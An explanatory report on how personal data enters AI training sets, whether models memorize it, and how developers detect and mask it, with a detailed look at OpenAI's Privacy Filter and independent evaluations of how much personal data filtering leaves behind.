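# Personal Data in AI Training: Removing It, Excluding Users' Data, and Proving What Was Used

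## How personal data enters a model and who asks about it

The AI models behind chatbots and image generators learn from very large collections of text, pictures and sound. Much of this material concerns real people, including their home addresses, work histories, forum posts, photographs and conversations with chatbots. Some people put the material online themselves, while others appear in it because someone else wrote about them or uploaded a file. Developers say they remove personal details before training and leave out the data of users who ask them to, but outsiders can rarely check. The dispute is over what developers should do for the people in the data, and how anyone could verify that they have done it.

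### Where the data come from

The open web supplies a large part of the training data. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has copied more than 300 billion web pages and adds three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Blogs and Wikipedia are among its most frequent domains. Common Crawl skips pages that need a login, which leaves out much social media. The EU's AI Act requires OpenAI and Anthropic to summarise their training data, and both list Common Crawl as a source, OpenAI in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Both companies also run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which visit websites and copy what they find. Each of the two models learned from more than ten trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or a piece of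 one. That is too much for people to read before training, so software sorts it.

Other collections never appeared on the open web. OpenAI has named a private video library and the Government of Iceland among its partners, and Anthropic mentions physical texts, purchased datasets and non-public datasets from businesses. The two companies' summaries describe the contents of the private datasets in one phrase each, OpenAI's as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts" and Anthropic's as covering "diverse domains and content types".

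Personal data also comes from users. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large US developers and found that all six appeared to train on customers' chats by default. The policies could also permit training on uploaded files and on health details mentioned in conversation. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records that this default took effect at Anthropic on 25 September 2025. The EU forms have one box for interactions with the model itself and another for the provider's other products. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked "no" in the first box and "yes" in the second, which covers ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so a reader who checked only the first box would wrongly conclude that OpenAI used no conversations for training.

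Developers also pay people to write training material. OpenAI describes working with vendors and with experienced professionals who produced examples of real office work. Anthropic says it may use data from its employees' use of internal models. Both companies also train on synthetic data, meaning text and images that earlier models generated.

### From a web page to a deployed model

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces how web data entered DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. The data starts on web pages, which are not always put online by the people they are about. For example, a photographer's company may upload a portrait for marketing without the subject's knowledge. Common Crawl then copies the page into its archive. CommonPool's curators took archive snapshots from 2014 to 2022, extracted image links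 and captions, and downloaded 16.8 billion images. They had 12.8 billion left after filtering out explicit and toxic material and removing overlaps with their test sets. They released the dataset as a table of links and captions, so anyone who wants the images runs a script that downloads them from the web again.

Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in the data that remained after filtering, and they estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. They also describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same type, and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the files was responsible, since the curators host no images.

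A company that builds a chatbot takes its data through several further stages. During preparation, software removes spam, duplicates and unwanted sites, and may search for personal details to delete or mask. Next comes pretraining, which uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the prediction slightly better. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's predictions are close to random at first, but after millions of sentences it predicts "right" or "around".

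Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, continues training the model on a smaller, more selective set of material: answers written by contractors, users' ratings, and some of users' conversations. The company then deploys the model in a product, which collects new conversations. The company can use these to train the next model, so a person who described a divorce to a chatbot in spring may be in the training data of a model released that autumn.

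### What counts as personal data

Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A name, an identification number, or facts about a person's physical, economic, cultural or social identity can identify someone.

Engineers more often use the term PII (personally identifiable information), by which they mean details such as names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. In practice, PII covers less than personal data does. For example, a forum page devoted to a village might include a post about "the only dentist in our village, who went back to work in March after her cancer treatment". The post contains no name, number or address, so a program that searches for PII would miss it. It is still personal data, and specifically health data, because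 every neighbour knows who the dentist is.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) gives browsing histories without names as another example, since the pattern of visited sites, or an IP address obtained elsewhere, can reveal whose they are. It adds that the EU's top court reads the definition to include opinions about a person as well as facts, and that information remains personal data after someone has made it public. California's privacy law, by contrast, leaves out most publicly available information, as King and colleagues note. Under EU law, data count as anonymous only if nobody could identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the technology of the day, so removing names may well not be enough. The EU's definition of personal data seems likely to stay. *EU member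 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep it in their position on a pending reform of the GDPR, though they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

The duties that come with personal data fall on what the GDPR calls the controller, the organisation or person that decides why and how to process the data. The person with the medical records was looking for a controller. The controller is easy to identify when a company trains on its own users' chats, but harder to identify for a web dataset, because an archive, a team of curators and a model developer each make some of the decisions.

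### What a model keeps

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with code that uses them to produce output. It doesn't contain the training documents as files. OpenAI says that its models "do not store or retain copies" of training data, and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain a subject without reciting the textbook. But the same page says that OpenAI removes duplicates "to reduce the risk of repeating training data", a risk that exists only if a model retains some of that data.

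The technical word is memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, define it loosely as a model's assigning unusually high probability to a particular training sequence, a sign that information about the sequence is encoded in the parameters. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

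$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

Here *p* is the prompt and *y* a continuation of ℓ tokens. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 50% chance, it will produce the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts; at 99% per token, it will do so about three times in five. General knowledge of English might be enough for a model to predict a stock legal formula that well, but not a stranger's phone number. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) confirms that phone numbers and email addresses from Common Crawl were in the training data of the models it examined.

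Extraction is narrower than memorization and occurs when someone gets the memorized text back out. The usual test, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sets out, feeds a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compares its continuation with the next 50. Getting a model to produce a text does not by itself prove that the model memorized it. Cooper and colleagues used a different procedure, which searches for prompts that draw out a chosen sentence, and got Meta's Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The model may well have memorized that line, but the same procedure also drew out a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. A sound claim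 of extraction therefore needs a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen.

Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data word for word. Such a wide range suggests that the amount depends on the model and the method. It is clearer that larger models memorize more, and that models are more likely to memorize passages that recur in the data.

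A person's data may be in three places. The raw dataset holds the page or chat itself, in readable form. The model's parameters may hold traces of it, which nobody can look up by name. The service's logs hold conversations and account records, and King and colleagues found that some developers keep chats indefinitely. Deleting data from one place doesn't remove it from the others, so a company can erase a chat from its logs while a model trained on it stays in use. Users can also mistake where a chatbot got a detail about them. Chatbots increasingly store details such as family members' names for later conversations. If a chatbot greets a user by asking about her daughter, it is probably using a saved note, and its parameters may contain nothing about the child.

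Lawyers disagree about whether a model's parameters can be personal data. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have said that language models contain none, because training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations; the Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report. Nolte and colleagues reply that format has never determined whether data is personal. A JPEG file is also unreadable to the eye, but it is personal data if it shows an identifiable face. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should judge case by case (EDPB, 2024). The evidence on memorization fits that conclusion better than a blanket denial, at least for any model from which someone has already extracted a person's details.

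### Four questions, and the people who ask them

Much of the confusion in this field comes from answering a different question from the one asked. For example, a nurse might have posted her résumé on a personal website in 2016.

She might ask what kinds of data a developer used. A public summary answers only in general terms, such as web pages, including those from Common Crawl. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that no provider names the specific websites it crawls.

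She might ask whether her own résumé was in the training data. Knowing that the developer used Common Crawl is not enough to answer this, because the crawl may have missed her site or a filter may have removed the page. Outsiders have tried to find out with membership inference, a family of statistical tests on a model's behaviour.

If the model can reproduce her phone number, and the comparison with unseen text supports the result, her data were almost certainly in the training set. If it can't, she has learned very little. Cooper and colleagues stress that failure to extract a passage is no evidence that it was absent from the training set, because models do not memorize everything and extraction does not recover everything they have memorized.

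She might also ask whether the use was lawful. This is separate from the questions above, because whether a model recites a page or retains no trace of it doesn't determine whether the developer had a legal basis for using it. In Europe OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests", a ground in the GDPR that does not require consent. Many developers do the same, but this practice has been legally contested, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). On 21 October 2026 EU governments backed a new article that would write this basis for AI training into the GDPR. It is not yet law, and the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

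Different groups ask different questions about personal data in training. Users mostly want to know about their own chats. People named on the web may have no account with the company and may not know that there is anything to ask. Authors ask about their works, and platforms ask about their sites. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train Claude. Regulators opened many inquiries after the launch of ChatGPT. The US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they built with it, but King and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no such action against a large language model developer. Courts need facts about particular records, and one side may hold all the evidence. Auditors and academics check whether developers have published statements about their training data and how useful those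 statements are. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has found 80 of the summaries that the EU requires and lists 46 models for which it found none.

There are five competing views of what developers owe all these people. Some would have developers remove personal details from the data before training starts. Others would let users decide, with a setting or a default that keeps their conversations out. A more demanding view builds on the GDPR's right of access and would require a developer to tell each person who asks whether it holds their data. The AI Act's drafters chose a general public summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that this summary is meant to make training data more transparent and to help people exercise their rights. The last view puts the burden of proof on the developer,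 who would lose the case whenever nobody can show what went into the model.

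## How developers remove personal details before training

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal details in text so that other software can mask them. OpenAI said it wants its models to "learn about the world, not about private individuals". The reasoning behind such tools is that if a developer removes every copy of a home address before training, the model cannot memorize it and nobody can extract it from the model later.

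Safeguards added after training offer less protection than removing personal details beforehand. OpenAI also trains its models to decline requests for private information, but this leaves any memorized details in the model's parameters, and an unusual request may still bring them out. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open Swiss models, cites the risk of memorization as the reason for removing personally identifiable information from the training data.

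Removing personal details before training also protects people who never ask for their data to be excluded. A nurse who put her résumé online in 2016 may never have heard of Common Crawl, and an opt-out would help her only if she knew it existed.

Removing personal details appears to do little harm to a model's performance. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, built an open dataset of three trillion tokens called Dolma. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the way Ai2 handled PII, whether by removing or masking it, made no difference to how well test models performed. A model has to learn what a phone number looks like, but it gains little from memorizing a particular person's. However, the test models were small and the masking changed only 0.02% of documents, so the result is weak evidence of how a filter that removed every name would affect performance.

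OpenAI does not try to remove every name from its training data. It says its models may use personal information to learn how names and addresses work in language and who public figures are. A developer who cleans data therefore has to decide which details to remove, then find them in trillions of words.

### Dropping sources and duplicates

*Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, a leaflet OpenAI published in August 2025, describes the company's steps in order. OpenAI first tries to avoid sites that restrict access or mainly collect personal or sensitive information. It then filters out known data aggregators, spam and illegal material, removes duplicates, and runs a masking tool over the rest.

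Excluding a people-search site from the training data removes everything on it, including details that no detector would recognise. But a blocklist covers only the sites that someone thought to add, and it is unlikely to include a nurse's personal website or a village forum that discussed a dentist's cancer treatment.

Developers may also drop sites whose owners object. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The Apertus team collected these files in January 2025 and applied them to pages crawled as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps this rule and the PII removal. Only the site's owner decides what the file says, so people described on someone else's site have no say in it.

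Removing duplicates makes memorization less likely. For its Olmo 3 models, Ai2 cut a collection of web documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates (*Olmo 3*, 2025). One copy of each passage remains, though, and a phone number can survive on several pages that differ in their other wording. Ai2 also later repeated documents that it rated as high quality, which brought back some of the repetition.

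### Patterns and checksums

Pattern matching finds personal details by their format, which a programmer describes in a notation called a regular expression, or regex. A regex for an email address might look for some letters or digits, an @ sign, a domain name, a dot and a short ending. Software can apply such a rule to a very large dataset with little computation, and anyone who reads the rule can predict what it will catch.

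*mOSCAR* (2024), which documents a multilingual collection of web pages and images, prints its rules for detecting personal details in full. The email rule allows only one dot after the @ sign, so as printed it would miss jane@example.co.uk. The passport rule accepts any string of six to fifteen capital letters and digits, so it would match the word LONDON.

Better rules also check the text around a match. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) describes a phone-number detector that rejects a match if another digit follows it, because the match is then probably part of a longer number. The detector also checks whether the nearby text is about an ISBN or a part number.

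Some numbers contain a check digit, which allows a further test. Payment cards use the Luhn check. Take 5555 5555 5555 4444, a number that payment companies publish for testing. Starting from the right, double every second digit, and subtract 9 from any result above 9:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 5 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 5 | 4 4 4 4 |
| After doubling | 1 5 1 5 | 1 5 1 5 | 1 5 1 5 | 8 4 8 4 |
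| Sum | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The total is 60, which divides by 10, so the number passes. If the last digit were 5, the total would be 61 and the number would fail. About one in ten random sixteen-digit strings passes by chance, so the check removes roughly 90% of the false alarms from order numbers and similar strings. It can't show that a bank issued the card; the number above passes but belongs to nobody. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a similar check, but phone numbers have none. The card rule in *mOSCAR* tests only the opening digits and the length.

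Pattern matching also cannot identify whose number it has found. *PhreshPhish* (2025) describes a dataset of genuine and fraudulent web pages. Its developers left phone numbers and email addresses in the genuine pages. Removing the personal ones would have required distinguishing them from customer support lines.

### Precision and recall

Two figures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of the true PII that it finds, and precision is the share of what it flags that really is PII:

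$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

*TP* is the number of correct matches (true positives), *FN* is the number of details the detector missed (false negatives), and *FP* is the number of false alarms (false positives). Suppose a batch of pages contains 200 personal phone numbers. A detector flags 180 strings, of which 150 are personal phone numbers and 30 are order codes. Its recall is 150/200, or 75%, and its precision is 150/180, or about 83%. A looser rule would probably find more of the 50 missed numbers, but it would also damage more order codes.

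A filter for personal details can miss some of them (low recall) or damage harmless text by mistake (low precision). The Apertus team did not scrub mathematics and code because false positives are so common there. For instance, a software version such as 10.2.0.1 has the same format as an IP address.

The number of items a filter masks doesn't show how many were real personal details or how many the filter missed. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports 13,373 masked items, including 541 supposed US Social Security numbers, in 2.7 million pieces of text from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. To find out how accurate the masking was, people have to label a sample of the text by hand. *SantaCoder* (2023) describes how the developers of an early code model did this with 400 code files that seemed likely to contain personal details.

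### Names and context

Names follow no fixed pattern, so a detector has to learn to recognise them. Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on labelled text to identify words that refer to people, places and organisations. The model must use the rest of the sentence to tell whether "Jordan" is a person or a country, an example from *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025). The paper also found that a recogniser trained on English did poorly on Spanish. Named-entity recognition would not catch the forum post about the dentist.

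Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, combines these methods. It scans a text with a set of recognisers, some of which match patterns and verify a checksum where one exists, while others use a named-entity model. Each match gets a type, a position and a confidence score, which can rise if a related word such as "passport" appears nearby. A second component then deletes, masks, replaces or encrypts the match. Users choose which recognisers to run and can add their own. The Moltbook dataset was screened with added patterns for passwords, software access keys and the phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, but it was not searched for names.

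Ai2 judged Presidio too slow for a dataset as large as Dolma and used regexes instead, accepting some loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues found that Presidio made errors on captions and on text inside images, so they used it only to flag material that they then checked by hand.

A named-entity model finds people's names but does not distinguish a nurse from a head of state. The phishing dataset was therefore filtered in two stages. A named-entity model looked for people's names in web addresses, and then a small language model classified each person as a public figure or a private individual. Pages whose addresses named private individuals were removed. The classification depends on the language model's knowledge, which may not include minor public figures such as a village mayor.

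Ai2 took another approach to the academic PDFs in Olmo 3's training data. A conference paper gives its authors' names and employers, and a bank statement might give a customer's, so Ai2 considered whether each type of document is meant for the public. One language model read the first page of each PDF and looked for sensitive details, such as government ID numbers or medical facts about a named person. A smaller model read the first 5,000 characters and described the type of document. Ai2 then applied rules to the two models' answers and discarded 4.9% of the PDFs. This approach would keep the conference paper and discard the bank statement, a distinction no regex could make. But a report that listed patients on page 30 would pass if its first page were harmless.

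### Deleting, masking or replacing

Deleting the whole document is the safest treatment but wastes the most text. Masking replaces the detail with a marker, so the model still learns where people write email addresses. Ai2 masked the details on Dolma's web pages with up to five matches and dropped pages with more. It dropped every Reddit post with a match because the posts are short.

A developer can also replace a personal detail with an invented value, which keeps the text natural. This is useful in computer code, where a marker might break the program. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a code model whose developers replaced names, email addresses, keys and passwords with markers, but replaced IP addresses with invented ones. *CIDR* (2026), on a dataset of industrial code, describes replacing each email address with an artificial one that contains a short identifier. If the same address always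 yields the same identifier, researchers can still see which changes one programmer made. However, someone who recognises part of that programmer's work could then attribute the rest.

All three treatments affect only what the detector found. If a filter masks the email address and phone number on the nurse's résumé, the page still shows who she is, where she trained and which hospitals employed her.

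### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI built Privacy Filter to find personal details using context throughout a text, efficiently enough for large datasets. Anyone can download it and run it on a laptop. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) describes the design in detail.

OpenAI began with a small language model that predicts the next token and replaced its final layer with one that labels each token. It also let the model use the text both before and after each token. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the words that mark Ben Morgan as a private person come after his name, so a model that reads only from left to right would have to label the name before seeing them.

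The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for each token, because a router picks just four of the 128 small subnetworks, called experts, in its layers. It labels all the tokens in one pass, whereas a chatbot rewriting the text without the personal details would have to generate every word again.

Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of detail:

| Category | What it covers |
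|---|---|
| Private person | Names, usernames and handles of private people |
| Private address | Locations or addresses associated with them |
| Private email | Personal email addresses |
| Private phone | Phone numbers associated with private people |
| Private URL | Web or IP addresses that identify a private person or are meant for a private audience |
| Private date | Birth dates and other dates that identify a private person |
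| Account number | Card, bank and other account numbers |
| Secret | Passwords, software access keys and other credentials |

A detail often runs over several tokens, so the model must also find where it starts and stops. For each category it has four labels: B for the beginning of a detail, I for the inside, E for the end and S for a detail that is a single token. One more label, O, marks ordinary text. Eight categories with four labels each, plus O, make 33. If each word were one token, the correct labels for OpenAI's example sentence would be:

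| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B person | E person | O | O | B address | I address | E address |

The model gives every token a score for each of the 33 labels. Choosing the most likely label for each token separately can produce an impossible sequence. The last three words, "12 3rd St.", illustrate this with invented probabilities. The model gives "12" a 70% chance of beginning an address (B) and a 30% chance of being ordinary text (O). It gives "3rd" a 50% chance of being ordinary text, a 40% chance of being inside an address and a 10% chance of beginning one. It gives "St." an 80% chance of ending an address (E) and a 20% chance of being ordinary text. The most likely labels are therefore B, O and E, which place ordinary text between the beginning and end of an address. A filter that followed these labels might mask "12" and "St." but leave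 "3rd" in the text.

Privacy Filter therefore chooses the best whole sequence. Only three sequences in the example obey the rules:

| Labels for "12", "3rd", "St." | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B, I, E | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.224 |
| O, O, O | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.030 |
| O, B, E | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.024 |

The top row wins, and the filter masks the whole address. In practice the software adds scores, which comes to the same thing as multiplying probabilities if the scores are their logarithms. It looks for the labels $l_1, \dots, l_T$ that maximise

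$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t(l_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} a(l_{t-1}, l_t)$$

together with a term for the start and one for the end of the text. Here $s_t$ is the model's score for a label at token *t*, and *a* is a score for moving from one label to the next, which rules out forbidden moves. Even seven tokens have about 43 billion possible label sequences. The Viterbi algorithm avoids trying them all. It works from left to right and, for each label at each token, keeps only the best sequence that ends there. This takes at most 33 × 33 comparisons per step.

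The scores for moving between labels also let users adjust the balance between precision and recall. A user who wants fewer false alarms can raise the score for staying in ordinary text. If this raised the all-ordinary sequence's result tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.30, the address would stay in. A hospital would probably want the opposite setting and accept losing some harmless words.

The filter replaces the details with markers, so the text reads "private person lives at private address". The card's version of the example continues with "Call him at" and a phone number, which the filter also masks. A model that trains on the result still learns how people pass on contact details.

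The filter accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but each of its eight layers processes a token using only the 128 tokens on either side. Information can pass from layer to layer, but these figures limit its reach to about 1,000 tokens in either direction. OpenAI tested the filter on texts that introduce a code word for an account number and give the number much later, and the filter missed more of the numbers as the distance grew. OpenAI suggests that the training data contained too few such cases, but the filter's limited reach is probably also part of the reason.

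### Why the filter keeps public facts

Most of the category names deliberately include the word "private". OpenAI's 2025 leaflet, which describes an earlier version of the tool, says the tool can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details, and an official business address from a home address. Simple detectors cannot do this, because they recognize that a string is a name or address but not whose it is. The distinction matters because a model trained without the names of public people could not answer questions such as who discovered radium or who governs France.

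OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to make the distinction using labelled examples, some synthetic and some annotated by its larger models. The distinction is hard to make. In the sample email in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks the sender's name and phone number, but also a product launch date and a project file number. The last two don't obviously identify a private person. OpenAI has also tuned an internal version with separate labels for private and public information, so that it can recognise an official state residence as a public address.

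The distinction also differs from the one in European law. Under the GDPR, facts about a public figure are still personal data, so a filter that worked exactly as OpenAI intends would leave a lot of personal data in the training set. OpenAI warns that the tool does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance, and reports 98% recall on one synthetic benchmark and much lower figures on some harder tests.

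### What developers publish about their filters

The filters that open projects describe for their web data are much simpler than Privacy Filter. FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset from the AI company Hugging Face, is important because other developers build on it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) covers PII removal in one sentence, and the *FineWeb Datasheet* adds that the filter uses regexes to find email addresses and public IP addresses. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model whose makers used the multilingual FineWeb-2, acknowledges that names and phone numbers may remain in that dataset and mentions a form for requesting their removal. Apertus also uses both datasets and adds a filter for international bank account numbers (IBANs).

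| Data | What the filter looks for | Method | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Email and public IP addresses | Regexes | Anonymised |
| Dolma, web pages | Email addresses, IP addresses, phone numbers | Regexes | Masked, or page dropped |
| Apertus, except maths and code | Email addresses, IP addresses, IBANs | Regexes | Masked |
| Olmo 3, PDFs | Sensitive details in documents not meant for the public | Two language models and a set of rules | Document dropped |
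| OpenAI's models | "A wide range of personal information", such as names, phone numbers and emails | Privacy Filter, in a version that OpenAI does not specify | Masked |

None of the three regex filters searches for names or home addresses. Olmo 3's filter is designed to catch more, but it applies to PDFs, which supplied only about 14% of the tokens in the main training mix. Web pages supplied 76%, and the report's main description of how Ai2 prepared them includes no step for PII. In addition to scrubbing, the Apertus team left about 2% of tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the model during training, which makes long passages harder to memorize word for word.

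OpenAI's tool is built to find much more than these regexes can, but the company says far less about what it did to its own data. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says only that OpenAI takes "steps to reduce the amount of personal information". Its consumer privacy page says OpenAI works to remove personal identifiers "wherever possible". In April 2025, the page on how OpenAI develops its models gave two examples of safeguards: excluding sources that aggregate personal data, and training models to refuse requests for private information. The current version adds filtering and removing duplicates, and drops an earlier statement that OpenAI does "not intentionally collect personal information" to train its models.

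The release of Privacy Filter only partly closed this gap. Outsiders can now test the public version on any text. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own work, but it hasn't said which models' training data that version cleaned, how it balanced precision and recall, or how much text was changed. For Dolma, Ai2 published how much text it changed and released both the dataset and the tools used to make it, so anyone can search the data to check whether the filter left in a particular phone number.

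## What removal misses and what it costs

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter had 98% recall and 94% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a collection of invented texts in six European languages. OpenAI didn't train the filter on the collection's training portion, so the test is fair, but invented texts are probably tidier than web pages. The filter did much worse when OpenAI made the texts harder, and outside researchers have since tested it on other kinds of writing.

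### Details without a clue

OpenAI generated three sets of about 1,200 short English examples to find out how much the filter depends on context. In one set, a clue comes just before the detail, such as "This is my home landline number:" before the digits. In another, the clue comes just after. The examples in the remaining set contain only the detail. Recall varied enormously by type:

| Type of detail | Recall with no clue | Recall after a clue |
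|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96% | 100% |
| Names | 89% | 99% |
| Passwords and keys | 36% | 71% |
| Phone numbers | 32% | 92% |
| Dates | 22% | 89% |
| Addresses | 21% | 41% |
| All types | 58% | 86% |

A filter can recognize an email address by its format, but a bare string of digits could be a phone number or a part number. Web pages often list addresses or phone numbers in a column under one heading, where a filter may have little more context than in the test without clues. The model card also lists a recall of 96% for what appears to be the same English test with the clue first, so the 86% may be too low.

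The filter also missed more personal data outside English. When the clue came first, recall in eleven other languages ranged from 72% in Turkish to 82% in Korean. On longer invented texts in thirteen languages, recall ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese. OpenAI warns that the filter is more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data, so its errors probably affect some communities more than others.

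Unusual formatting caused further misses. Recall was 67% on examples with digits spelled out as words and 63% on examples with odd spacing. People sometimes write their phone numbers this way on forums to keep crawlers from collecting them, which may also keep the filter from detecting them.

### Why an outside evaluation scored lower

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the public version on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. He reports results mainly as F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in one number between 0 and 1:

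$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is low if either of the two is low. Four of his English or mostly European-language results show how much the score depends on the text:

| Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 |
| Financial documents | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Medical questions | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 |
| People's names in general English text | 0.677 | 0.281 | 0.397 |

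On the general-text benchmark, F1 was close to zero for Ukrainian (0.03) and Farsi (0.04), which use the Cyrillic and Arabic scripts.

The top row and OpenAI's 98% come from tests on the same collection, and much of the difference between them comes from the scoring. OpenAI's headline figure counts tokens, so if the filter masks "12 3rd" but leaves "St.", it gets credit for most of the address. Uppala gives credit only if the filter marks exactly where a detail begins and ends, so the same result counts as both a miss and a false alarm. When OpenAI scored whole details, its F1 fell from 0.960 to 0.926. Uppala also used a sample of 2,000 texts, and OpenAI corrected some labels before scoring, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

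The medical score is low mainly because of low precision, which is partly due to how the benchmark, SPY, is labelled. Its labels cover only the details of the person asking the question. If a patient mentions her doctor by name and the filter masks the name, that counts as an error, although most hospitals would want the name masked. OpenAI got similar results on SPY, with 41% precision and 80% recall. After OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of SPY's training examples, F1 rose to 0.96. A developer can therefore adapt the filter to a particular kind of text, but has to label examples first.

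The near-zero scores come from MultiCoNER, a benchmark for a different task: finding names in encyclopedic and news text. Many of the people in such text are public figures, whom OpenAI designed the filter to leave alone. Uppala attributes the low scores to the change in the type of text and to gaps in the filter's training data. In either case, the scores don't measure how many private people's names the filter would miss. The filter scored only 0.05 on MultiCoNER in Italian, which uses the Latin alphabet, yet OpenAI measured 96% recall on Italian personal details. OpenAI also found 86% recall in Arabic and 89% in Russian on its invented texts. The filter seems weaker in these languages than in English, but it doesn't fail completely.

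The filter still did better than Presidio, which scored 0.431 on PII-Masking-300k and 0.273 on the medical questions with its default settings. Privacy Filter's most worrying result may be on the financial documents, where it missed about half of the labelled details, including employers' names and descriptions of benefits.

### From one detail to a whole document

Recall describes single details, but a person is exposed if even one important detail remains. Suppose a document contains ten identifiers and a filter finds each with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains is

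$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

or 18%. With 26 identifiers it would be 41%.

A filter's misses tend to cluster, because a filter that fails to recognise an unusual surname once will probably fail on it again further down the page. Suppose 1,000 documents contain ten identifiers each, and the filter misses 200 of the 10,000. If the misses fell at random, about 183 documents (18%) would keep at least one identifier. If they all fell in the same 20 documents, those 20 would keep all ten of their identifiers and the rest would keep none. The 18% figure may therefore overstate how many people are exposed and understate how badly each of them is exposed.

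Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested Privacy Filter and several other tools on whole documents. He generated 1,000 contracts, letters, staff records and medical summaries in British English, with about 26 details in each. Privacy Filter left at least one complete detail visible in 81% of them. Many of the details it missed were names of organisations, which it doesn't look for. Counting only the types of detail it covers, it left at least one visible in 33% of the documents.

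In the same test, errors by a different detector, GLiNER Guard, clustered in messy documents. It left a complete personal detail visible in 38% of the clean documents and in 86% of those to which Beskorovainyi had added typing errors and odd number formats. These changes made almost no difference to Privacy Filter's results. GLiNER Guard also sometimes masked a full name in the body of a letter but missed a shorter form in the signature, which can identify the person despite the correct masking above it. Beskorovainyi wrote the document generator and a competing tool, so his figures are better evidence that long documents are hard than of how the products rank.

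### What remained in CommonPool

A real dataset gives a better idea of what cleaning leaves behind. Hong and colleagues could not inspect all 12.8 billion image-caption pairs in CommonPool, so in April 2025 they downloaded a version with a random 0.1% of them (12.8 million). About a fifth of the image links no longer worked.

To estimate the number of résumés, the researchers searched the text inside the images for words such as "curriculum vitae" and downloaded 3,634 possible matches. Removing illegible images and obvious fakes left 805. They then searched for each person online and confirmed 168 résumés, counting only those that shared at least three facts, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year, with a LinkedIn profile or news article. Because the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, this corresponds to about 168,000 résumés in the whole, with a 95% confidence interval of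 136,000 to 200,000. The figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range.

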